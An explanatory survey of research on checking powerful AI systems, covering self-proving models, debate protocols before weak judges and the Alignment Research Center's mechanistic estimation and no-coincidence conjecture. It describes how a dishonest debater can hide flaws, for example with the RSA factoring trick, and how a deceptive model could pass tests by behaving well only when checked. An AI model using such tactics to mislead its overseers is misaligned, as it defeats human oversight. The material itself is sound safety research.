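The same methods help people who receive statistics rather than a model. An analyst might report the averages of $n$ measurements that follow a Gaussian distribution with a known spread. Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Alistair Stewart showed in 2017 that checking the claimed averages to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon^2$ samples, while estimating them takes about $n/\varepsilon^2$. With 10,000 measurements, checking takes about a hundredth as much data as estimating.

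In 2018, Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur studied interactive proofs for more general claims about a distribution. In their model, the honest prover may know the distribution completely, but a real analyst has only a sample. Mutreja and Shafer later extended the approach of Goldwasser and her co-authors from trained models to general statistical algorithms. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) gives protocols for further classes of functions, including cases where the prover and verifier have the same kind of access to the data but the verifier uses much less of it. Other work on Shafer's list covers quantum learning and strategies in games.

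Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that scientists could use such protocols to check certain studies with less new data than a full replication would need. They stress that this would not address most causes of the replication crisis, such as researchers' incentives.

### Models that prove each answer

These guarantees about quality are all averages. If a model gets 90% of algebra questions right and gives a student the answer 42, the student doesn't know whether that answer is among the wrong 10%. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) propose training the model to prove each answer to a fixed verification program $V$.

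People write $V$ for one particular task and prove that it is sound. For every question, every wrong answer and every possible prover, $V$ accepts with probability at most $s$. The model's quality is measured separately, by its verifiability:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu,\; y \sim P(x)}\bigl[V \text{ accepts the model's proof of } y\bigr],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of questions and $P$ is the model. This is an average, so the model may fail to prove some of its answers. Soundness holds for each answer, even if the question is unusual or the model is trying to deceive the user.

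Soundness limits how often wrong answers pass, but most of the answers that $V$ accepts could still be wrong if the model is rarely right, for example if $s$ is 1% and the model is right only once in 1,000 questions. The user can solve this by repeating the check on each answer with new random questions until $s$ is tiny.

The experiment uses the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53. As proof, the model supplies the coefficients 1 and $-1$, and $V$ checks that $1 \times 212 - 1 \times 159 = 53$ and that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, 53, so no common divisor can be larger. A wrong answer never passes this kind of check, so $s$ is zero.

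Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such a model:

- In transcript learning, the model learns to imitate proofs that $V$ has accepted. An ordinary program can supply these if it can construct proofs efficiently. For some tasks it is easier to start from a solution and build a matching question.
- In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own proofs, and training reinforces those that $V$ accepts. This needs no examples, but the model must already succeed some of the time.

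They prove that transcript learning works under certain conditions. One of these is concavity, a mathematical property that neural networks generally lack. In the theorem, the number of examples grows with the square of the proof's length, so a proof twice as long needs four times as many examples.

The researchers trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

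| Training | Correct answers | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, the model gave a correct answer without a valid proof for 38.5% of the pairs, so a rejected proof doesn't show that the answer is wrong. Training with verifier feedback helped, but took over a month on one graphics processor. Adding steps from Euclid's algorithm to the training proofs worked better, and comparable runs took about 75 minutes. The models also proved answers that needed more steps than their training examples, so they had learned to do more than copy out the algorithm.

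The experiment is only a demonstration, since any computer can find a greatest common divisor almost instantly. Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers have since used on full-scale language models, as an implementation of their second method. But many such rewards compare the model's answer with a known solution, which works in training but not for a user with a new question, who has no solution to compare with.

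Each self-proving model also handles only one task, and somebody has to write a sound verifier for it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier too, so nobody has to write it, but a trained verifier comes with no proof that it rejects every wrong answer. For many questions people ask language models, such as whether a plan is wise or a summary is fair, no one knows how to write $V$, because only a human can judge the answer.

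## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

For such questions, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to help the human judge with a second AI system. Both systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Developers would train the systems by having them debate each other many times, much as the program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself.

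Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. They never discuss beaches or average temperatures. But if both debaters are strong, each makes the point that most weakens the other's case, so this one line of argument is evidence about all the arguments they left out. In the same way, a weak Go player can get a good idea of which of two professionals is better by watching one game and counting the score.

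The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his co-authors say that only experiments can show where this is true, but they also offer an argument from complexity theory.

### How far an efficient judge can reach

For this argument they replace the human with an efficient program $H$ that answers yes or no. If $H$ has to answer questions alone, it can handle only problems that are easy to solve. If an AI system supplies a solution $x$ and $H$ checks it, $H$ can handle all of NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. With two debaters, Alice wins on question $q$ if

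$$\exists x\, \forall y:\; H(q, x, y) = 1,$$

meaning that she can make a statement $x$ that convinces $H$ whatever Bob replies. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most theorists believe it is much larger. Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE there is an efficient judge for whom optimal play produces the right answer.

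A dispute over a long computation shows how this works. Suppose a program runs for $2^{20}$ steps, or 1,048,576, and Alice lies about the final contents of its memory. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice also has to state the contents after 524,288 steps. If her final result is wrong, she has made a mistake in at least one half. Either her midpoint doesn't follow from the start, or her end doesn't follow from her midpoint.
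2. Bob says which half is wrong, and Alice states the contents in the middle of that half.
3. They continue in this way. The disputed stretch shrinks to 262,144 steps, then 131,072, and after 20 rounds to a single step.
4. The judge carries out that step and compares the result with Alice's claim.

If Alice tells the truth throughout, every half Bob can dispute is correct, so he loses at the last step. The judge checks only one of the million steps, whether or not Alice lies.

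Another 20 rounds would cover a trillion steps. A program whose memory and current position together take up 1,000 bits can be in at most $2^{1000}$ states, so if it hasn't stopped after that many steps, it never will. A thousand rounds are therefore enough for any such program, which is why the limit on debate is memory rather than running time.

The judge doesn't have to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) have one debater, Alice, write down the result of every operation in a circuit of logic gates, while the other, Bob, names one gate that he says is wrong. For a circuit with $2^{20}$ gates, the judge reads 20 bits to identify the gate and 3 more for its claimed output and two inputs. They prove that for every problem efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm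 of the input's size. But checking one logic gate is much easier than judging one sentence of a contract, so the result doesn't translate directly into human working time.

### What the theorem takes for granted

An honest Alice has to state the true midpoint, and in general she can find it only by running the program herself. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, but no machine will ever run a program for $2^{1000}$ steps. Irving and his co-authors call their complexity results "analogies only".

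The theorem also assumes a judge who makes no errors. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a debater trained to win would learn to exploit this. The 2018 paper suggests a majority vote of several judges, which helps against individual mistakes but not against prejudices that most judges share.

Another difficulty arises if the disputed program simulates something random, because Alice can choose the outcomes. She might claim that a fair coin came up heads a thousand times in a row, and Bob could not point to any single toss that was impossible.

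The case for debate also assumes optimal play. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that the 2018 paper doesn't formally analyse the game the debaters play. Irving and colleagues themselves worry that training could cycle. Two debaters might become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Chen and colleagues add that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of which tells the truth, and doubt that developers can count on either condition.

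### Limiting the honest debater's work

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) drop the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. They require that it be able to win in polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited time. They also want the number of human judgements to stay constant however long the task is.

Their example is an AI system that drafts contracts, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. Reading every draft during training would take a lawyer far too long. Instead, Alice writes out each step of the reasoning behind the contract, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and the lawyer judges only that step. An honest Alice does little more work than the task requires, and an honest Bob only has to check her steps.

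People often disagree about such steps, so a second protocol treats a human judgement as a random answer. For example, Alice might be reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a group of people, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. When the reasoning needs a random choice, Alice and Bob each contribute a random number and use the sum, so neither can control the result.

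The number of judgements in this protocol grows with $K^2$, where $K$ measures how strongly a small shift in people's opinions can change the final answer. It does not grow with the length of the reasoning, but it is enormous. The judge collects $192d^2\log 100$ opinions, where $d$ is at least $150K$, so even $K = 1$ takes about 20 million. (The researchers also checked a version of the theorem with the proof-checking software Lean, and its constants differ.)

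The more basic limitation is that Alice must be able to write out a complete argument that people could check step by step if they had the time. Strong AI systems may give many correct answers that they can't support with such an argument.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In the original proposal, debaters break a claim into smaller claims and pursue only one of them, so they don't write out everything. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported that when people debated physics questions this way, the dishonest side could often build an argument that was certainly wrong somewhere, although neither side could say where.

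Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. An efficient test shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater nevertheless claims that it has no factors, because there are none below some number $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these two claims is false. But repeatedly identifying the false claim and splitting its range in half would reveal a factor after about a thousand steps, and nobody knows how to find one efficiently. The dishonest debater can therefore use the halving that makes debate so powerful in the theorem to avoid being caught.

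A judge might learn to distrust this trick, since testing whether a number is prime is known to be much easier than factoring it. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by the physics debates, which included questions about icebergs and a ball on a string. The dishonest debater defends a wrong answer in these debates by repeatedly picking a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. After many such choices, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

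The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody has found a mistake, because honest arguments can look the same. One honest argument about icebergs had more than 20 parts before the debaters had followed two branches to the end. A dishonest opponent can say that such an argument must contain an error somewhere, just as an honest opponent of a flawed argument would. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of an individual claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

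They concluded that when debaters have limited power, one can trust little more than what those debaters could verify with their own computing resources. This reduces the power of debate from PSPACE to MA, a complexity class like NP except that the checker may use random numbers. Doubly-efficient debate works within this limit and requires Alice to write out the whole argument.

### Betting on Bob's estimates

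Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to breaking claims into parts but no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, and Bob only estimates probabilities:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward, which is larger on average the more probable Bob thinks her answer is.
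2. Alice bets that Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random according to Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the claim. If the result differs from his earlier estimate in the direction Alice bet on, she wins the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
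5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 start again with Bob's estimate for it. The stakes are now higher by a fixed factor $\rho$.
6. At the lowest level, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities and settles the last bet.

Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten at the lowest level, and neither debater knows which it is. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. This implies that Alice's overall claim is false, so she earns little from it. If she now picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low, she wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once. On average she gains

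$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Bob has avoided a loss without finding the flaw.

The general proof uses the same idea as computational undetectability. For every strategy Alice could use, there is a Bob whose estimates she cannot distinguish from the correct answers, averaged over many questions. He needs only moderately more computation than she does. But the procedure that constructs this Bob uses the correct answers, so nobody could run it. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists but leaves open whether training would find him.

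### Why the argument must be stable

An honest Alice also has to be able to win. The theorem assumes that she knows the answers to all her subclaims, but this doesn't guarantee that she can win. Suppose her argument has 1,000 steps, all correct and all necessary. Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that every step is equally likely to be the wrong one. He then declares the whole argument false, but his estimate for each step is off by only 0.1%, so Alice has almost nothing to win by disputing any one of them.

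Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be $\rho$-stable, which means that whenever the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. For the argument with 1,000 necessary steps, $\rho$ is 1,000. For a review of 60 drug studies, of which 40 found that the drug works, $\rho$ is only about 4, because overturning the majority would require ten of those 40 to be wrong. Each of the 40 would therefore have to be wrong with a probability of about one in four.

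Stability keeps Bob from spreading a large error too thinly across subclaims. If he is wrong about a claim by some amount and doesn't contradict himself, he must be wrong about at least one subclaim by at least that amount divided by $\rho$. Alice picks that subclaim. The error may shrink by a factor of $\rho$ at each level, but the stakes grow by the same factor.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities, which describe how likely one answer is given the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and helped correct it, and the July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each answer instead.

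The computation this method needs grows quickly. Over $d$ levels, it guarantees an honest Alice an average gain of only $1/\rho^{d+1}$. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, that is 1 in 4,096, and Bob's estimates have to be accurate enough for such a small difference to matter. His computation grows with the square of $\rho^{d+1}$, which is about 17 million in this example. It also grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each level, so ten subclaims contribute a factor of about a billion. The older method of picking subclaims at random would need around $10^5$ debates to expose one hidden flaw in a tree of this size, while the new one needs on the order of $4^5$, or about 1,000, before training gets a useful signal.

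Bob can defeat a true claim if every argument for it is unstable, so the protocol rejects some correct answers in order to be safe. Many mathematical proofs are unstable in this way. The researchers suggest checking mathematical steps with proof software such as Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The guarantee for wrong answers also holds only on average, so it doesn't ensure the right verdict in any particular debate. The theorem doesn't cover debaters who hide information in the wording of their subclaims, or mistakes that most people make. Such mistakes are especially serious because the human judgement at the lowest level has the highest stakes.

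### Experiments with weak judges

The 2018 paper included a small test with handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of an image, and with random pixels it classified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

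In these tests the liar had to name one digit at the start. When any wrong verdict counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The successful lies also clustered around the judge's weak points, such as mistaking a 4 for a 9. The debaters chose their moves by simulating 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, so the experiment came fairly close to the optimal play the theorem assumes. But neither debater could lie about a pixel, and the game had no long arguments in which to hide a flaw.

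Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debates in ordinary language in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models argued for different answers to a question about a story that they could read but the judge could not. Language models acting as judges chose the right answer 48% of the time without a debate and 76% of the time after reading one. For human judges, the figures were 60% and 88%.

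In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges and added tasks such as mathematics and programming. On every task, judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single model argue for a randomly assigned answer. They were also more accurate after a debate than when answering alone if the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but this second comparison gave mixed results on the other tasks.

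These experiments show that debate can pass information to a judge who lacks it. They provide less evidence about the case debate was designed for, in which the judge and the debaters have the same information but the debaters reason much better. They also don't test the conditions of the later theorems, because nobody measured the stability of the arguments and the debaters had not trained against each other until neither could improve. The 2020 physics debates were a harder test in one respect, because people deliberately looked for dishonest strategies that would work and found one.

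More recent progress has been mainly theoretical. In the 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still leave training language models with prover-estimator debate to future experiments. They recommend keeping Bob's estimates and the bets on his consistency, but expect practical training may need more flexible rules than the theorem's.

### What is the question under debate?

When OpenAI recruited Aaronson in 2022, its alignment team was most excited about debate as a research direction. The team wanted to know whether theorems on interactive proofs could show how a weak but trustworthy verifier might force a powerful AI system to tell the truth. Aaronson's objection that nobody knows how to state mathematically that "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" applies here too, though he still hopes the approach will prove useful.

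Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a way around this objection in their 2023 paper, before Aaronson raised it in his talk. They treat human judgement as an oracle, so the debate is about whether people would approve of the reasoning if they examined every step.

This works because the judge only has to check one step, and that step can be a question to a person. By contrast, the proof that a single prover can convince a verifier of any claim in PSPACE rewrites the whole computation as polynomials. That requires a formula for every part, and there is no formula for a human's opinion. Theorists say a result "relativizes" if it still holds when everyone can consult the same oracle. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team argues that a result on interactive proofs has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

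Chen and colleagues recover part of this with a single prover, which would avoid debate's need for two evenly matched systems. Their method requires that the final answer stay the same if a small share $\varepsilon$ of the human judgements is wrong, so it doesn't cover a contract that one misplaced comma can ruin. When the condition holds, the verifier needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ judgements, or about 100 if $\varepsilon$ is 1%.

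Replacing the definition with human judgement answers only part of Aaronson's objection. If people consistently misjudge some kind of step, the protocol rewards the debater who exploits the mistake. The 2023 paper lists such errors as an open problem.

Barnes and Christiano have a narrower goal than defining good behaviour. They want a system to tell people everything it knows about the consequences of any plan it recommends, so that people can reject plans whose consequences they dislike. That turns part of the problem into questions of fact, which suit debate better. But Aaronson's sentence also covers what the system will do after its release, in situations that never came up in training. Debating a plan that the system has put forward doesn't show that it will always put its plans forward.

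## Explaining why a neural network behaves as it does

Developers may be able to predict what a system will do in new situations by studying its weights. They can't do this by queries alone, because nobody can try every input. But a large model has billions of weights, and developers can have them all without understanding them. How far anyone can explain a network depends on what people can learn from its weights in polynomial time beyond what queries would show, which is a question Aaronson has asked.

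### Hard cases and ordinary ones

In the worst case, having a network's weights helps very little in explaining its behavior. Suppose someone wants to know whether any input makes a network output 1. ReLU units can carry out logical operations. If $x$ and $y$ are bits, $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ is 1 only when both are 1, and $1 - x$ flips a bit. One can therefore turn any logical formula into a network that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. A method that efficiently answered the question for every network could also efficiently solve every problem in NP, which makes the question NP-hard. Trying every input to a network with 100 input bits would take about 40 trillion years at a billion tries per second.

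The other barrier is obfuscation, which an attacker can use to defeat every efficient defender in the backdoor game of Christiano, Hilton and colleagues. But both barriers involve networks that someone has built to be hard to understand, and ordinary training isn't designed to produce such networks. Trained networks might therefore be easier to understand, just as many large instances of NP-hard problems are easy to solve in practice. They might also be hard to understand for reasons unrelated to either barrier. To find out, theorists need a precise question about networks that nobody designed to be difficult.

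### Estimates that are neither proofs nor samples

The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley that Christiano leads, wants to predict a network's behaviour with heuristic arguments. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the basic rule, which is to treat two quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

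Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number $x$, about one number in $\ln x$ is prime. If the primality of $x$ and $x + 2$ were unrelated, there would be about 6,250 such pairs below a million. But if $x$ is an odd prime, $x + 2$ is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 then lowers the estimate by a quarter, and divisibility by larger primes makes smaller corrections. With all the corrections, the estimate is about 8,250, and the true number is 8,169.

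This estimate is heuristic, so a further argument could change it, which can't happen with a proof. Nobody has even proved that there are infinitely many twin primes. Sampling, by counting the twin primes in a few random ranges and scaling up, would also give an estimate, but it would not explain why the number is what it is. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives other examples of heuristic arguments, including one for Fermat's Last Theorem that Erdős and Ulam published in 1971, more than twenty years before the proof.

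The centre wants a general program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes any mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it and returns a best guess of its value. Christiano and his co-authors list properties that such a program should have, but no known candidate has them all. Their main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts good uses of the independence assumption without accepting spurious arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) further proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if its estimates for problems like twin primes were reliably a quarter too low, it should already have raised them.

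For a neural network, the quantity might be the average error or the probability of a catastrophic action. Most researchers who study the insides of networks look for explanations that people can understand, and accept explaining only part of the network. The centre wants to explain the whole network, but its explanations only have to be usable by a program. They may be as long as the network and no easier for a person to read.

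### The no-coincidence conjecture

The plan assumes that explanations exist. Mathematicians tend to believe this about their own subject. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of $\pi$ instead of 10%, they would expect to find a reason. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers calls this expectation the no-coincidence principle.

In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Gowers' idea becomes a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. Every gate in such a circuit can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. The circuit takes $3n$ bits and returns $3n$ bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. According to the conjecture, there is an efficient verifier that reads a circuit and a proposed explanation, such that:

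- for every circuit with this property, the verifier accepts some explanation of polynomial length;
- for 99% of random circuits, it accepts no explanation at all.

A circuit that flips every bit has the property because inputs ending in zeros give outputs ending in ones. A verifier could easily check that explanation.

Aaronson describes a version for neural networks with random Gaussian weights. The network takes $2n$ bits and returns $n$ numbers. The coincidence is that no input makes all of them negative. He suggests thinking of an all-negative output as the model deciding to kill all humans.

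With $n = 10$, there are $2^{20}$ inputs, or 1,048,576. Each of the ten outputs is negative about half the time, so an input gives ten negative numbers with probability $2^{-10}$. One therefore expects about

$$2^{20} \times 2^{-10} = 1024$$

all-negative outputs. If the outputs for different inputs were independent, the probability of having none would be

$$(1 - 2^{-10})^{2^{20}} \approx e^{-1024},$$

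or about one in $10^{445}$. The numbers are the same for a reversible circuit with $n = 10$, which has $2^{20}$ inputs ending in ten zeros.

One input with an all-negative output is enough to show that a network lacks the property. The conjecture implies that when no such input exists, there is always a short reason to believe this that a computer can check, although finding the reason might still be hard.

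The reason can fall short of a proof. For example, a reversible circuit might leave its first $n$ bits unchanged and thoroughly scramble the other $2n$. For inputs ending in $n$ zeros, only the middle $n$ bits affect how the output ends. That leaves $2^n$ cases, each with a $2^{-n}$ chance of ending in zeros, so the expected number of such cases is one, and the chance of none is about 37%. Observing that the first $n$ bits stay the same thus makes a seemingly extremely unlikely coincidence only mildly surprising. The verifier should accept this observation as an explanation, even though it will then also accept some circuits of this kind that lack the property.

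If the verifier could never accept a circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Every true claim that a problem has no solution would then have a short proof, which most theorists doubt. Letting the verifier wrongly accept 1% of random circuits makes the conjecture much weaker.

### Luck, structure and Aaronson's doubt

At $n = 10$, some circuits could still have the property by luck. The centre suggests random circuits with $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, and for $n = 10$ there are up to about $2^{26{,}000}$ of these. At $n = 20$, there are up to about $2^{231{,}000}$, but the probability that a given circuit has the property by luck falls to about $2^{-1{,}500{,}000}$. If random circuits behave like random permutations, luck alone would probably not produce even one circuit with the property, so any circuit that has it must have it because of how it is built.

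Aaronson is sceptical because this reason may not be possible to state briefly or check efficiently. He suspects that a network with the property may, by default, have it for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". He still likes the question, because either answer would reveal something about the prospects for explaining networks. He also notes that someone could make a stronger conjecture, that a program can efficiently recognise the coincidence without any explanation.

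If the conjecture is false, the Alignment Research Center may lose confidence that networks are explainable in its sense and look for a new research direction. But the conjecture could also fail because of a flaw in its wording. Hilton, a researcher at the centre, says the centre would have to abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random reversible circuits had the property, because the property would no longer be a great coincidence.

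An earlier version, about ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input, had this problem. Many kinds of deep random circuit give the same output whatever the input, so always outputting 1 isn't surprising. A verifier could also have tested a few random inputs instead of relying on an explanation.

### Which random networks are random enough

Random neural networks can have the same defect, depending on the activation function (the nonlinear step each unit applies). In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) worked out which activation functions avoid it.

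They follow two inputs through a network with random weights and ask how strongly the resulting values in each layer are correlated. The weights are scaled so that the variance stays at 1. If the correlation in one layer is $k$, the correlation in the next is

$$C(k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z_1)\,\sigma(z_2)]}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]},$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are standard Gaussian numbers with correlation $k$. When $k = 0$, the two numbers are independent and the top of the fraction becomes $(\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)])^2$. If $\sigma$ has a nonzero mean, even unrelated values become correlated in the next layer. If its mean is zero, they stay unrelated.

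Dunbar and Aaronson prove that for a nonlinear $\sigma$, the correlation between any two inputs that aren't multiples of each other dies away with depth exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}[\sigma(z)] = 0.$$

The function tanh meets this condition because its positive and negative values cancel. ReLU doesn't, since it is never negative. Its mean is

$$\int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399,$$

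so subtracting $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ from ReLU solves the problem. (Aaronson's written version of his talk has $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, which would leave a mean of about $-0.165$. The paper has the right constant.)

If two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5, three layers of ordinary ReLU raise it to 0.61, then 0.68, then 0.74, and further layers keep raising it towards 1. Three layers of the shifted version lower it to 0.43, then 0.36, then 0.29. In a deep network with ordinary ReLU, nearly all inputs end up with nearly the same output, so if one input doesn't give an all-negative output, probably no input does.

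The theorem makes the question meaningful but doesn't establish the figure of $e^{-1024}$. Even if every pair of outputs were exactly independent, we could conclude only that the chance of no all-negative output is at most about one in 1,000 for $n = 10$. Reaching $e^{-1024}$ requires all the outputs to be independent at once. The theorem also relies on an approximation from physics-style calculations for wide networks, and the width generally has to grow exponentially with the depth. In networks of polynomial size, the remaining dependence between outputs is only polynomially small, while for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small.

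The conjecture printed in the paper gives the network $n$ input bits instead of $2n$. With $n = 10$, a random network would then produce, on average, one all-negative output across its 1,024 inputs, and about 37% of random networks would produce none. No verifier could accept all of that 37% and still reject 99% of random networks. Aaronson's version with $2n$ bits avoids this problem. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

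### Competing with sampling

Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center has concentrated on a more practical test of its ideas, whether a program can estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as well as by running the network on random inputs. Its *Competing with sampling* explains why this matters for safety. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing a single catastrophe by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate each one's probability from about a million runs and multiply the results.

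The centre wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", a term it hasn't formally defined. The main rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a rough heuristic argument predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. If there are $2^{20}$ inputs, a mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^{20}$, or about 0.0001, because the tests change the prediction only for those 100 inputs. It could give 1 only with an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

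This looks perverse for an ordinary function, but it keeps a deceptive model from fooling the estimator by behaving well in every test.

The centre conjectures that every network has an explanation that lets a mechanistic estimator match the accuracy of sampling in the same computing time. Under this conjecture, which the centre calls the matching sampling principle, the explanation can be no longer than the network's weights, up to a constant factor. The first version of the principle was trivial because the explanation could have contained the answer. The current version requires one explanation to help with many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

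Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proved a result of this kind for networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer.) Their program describes the distribution of values in each layer and works out from the weights how the next layer changes it, without ever running the network.

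The simplest description uses only means and variances. If the value entering a ReLU unit is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is 0.399, as in the calculation above. Multiplying these averages by the weights gives the mean values entering the next layer. But those values aren't exactly Gaussian, and different units are correlated. Wu and colleagues therefore track cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with means, variances and covariances. The higher-order ones are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far the true distribution is from Gaussian. Tracking cumulants up to order $K$ reduces the mean squared error to about $1/n^K$ for a network of width $n$.

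Sampling takes on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps to reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, while the best new method takes on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small errors. It bounds the average error over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee a good estimate for any particular network.

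The researchers tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256, measuring cost by the number of arithmetic operations.

| Hidden layers | Result compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times better |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | worse once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

The program often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised it for the hardware. Theory predicts that it would again outperform sampling on deep networks if they were wider, but nobody knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit.

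The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. In one test, the program estimated how often an output unit's input exceeds 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. Its relative error was under 30% even for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. The 5,695 runs would include such an event only about 1% of the time, so random sampling would nearly always estimate the probability as zero.

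Developers could in principle train a model to reduce such an estimate, and so teach it to avoid a disaster that never occurred in training. Wu and colleagues tried training on mechanistic estimates by having a network of width 8 imitate a random network of width 16. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

### What the training process could reveal

The method works well on random networks because their values are close to Gaussian. In a trained network, a few particular higher-order cumulants may matter a great deal. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests giving the estimator advice about which ones to track and updating that advice at each training step.

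A program that monitors training might also avoid the problem of obfuscation. It could record a mechanism as training builds it into the weights, before anything scrambles it. The centre hopes to produce the explanation in about the time that training takes. This would roughly double the cost of building a model, which the centre considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe.

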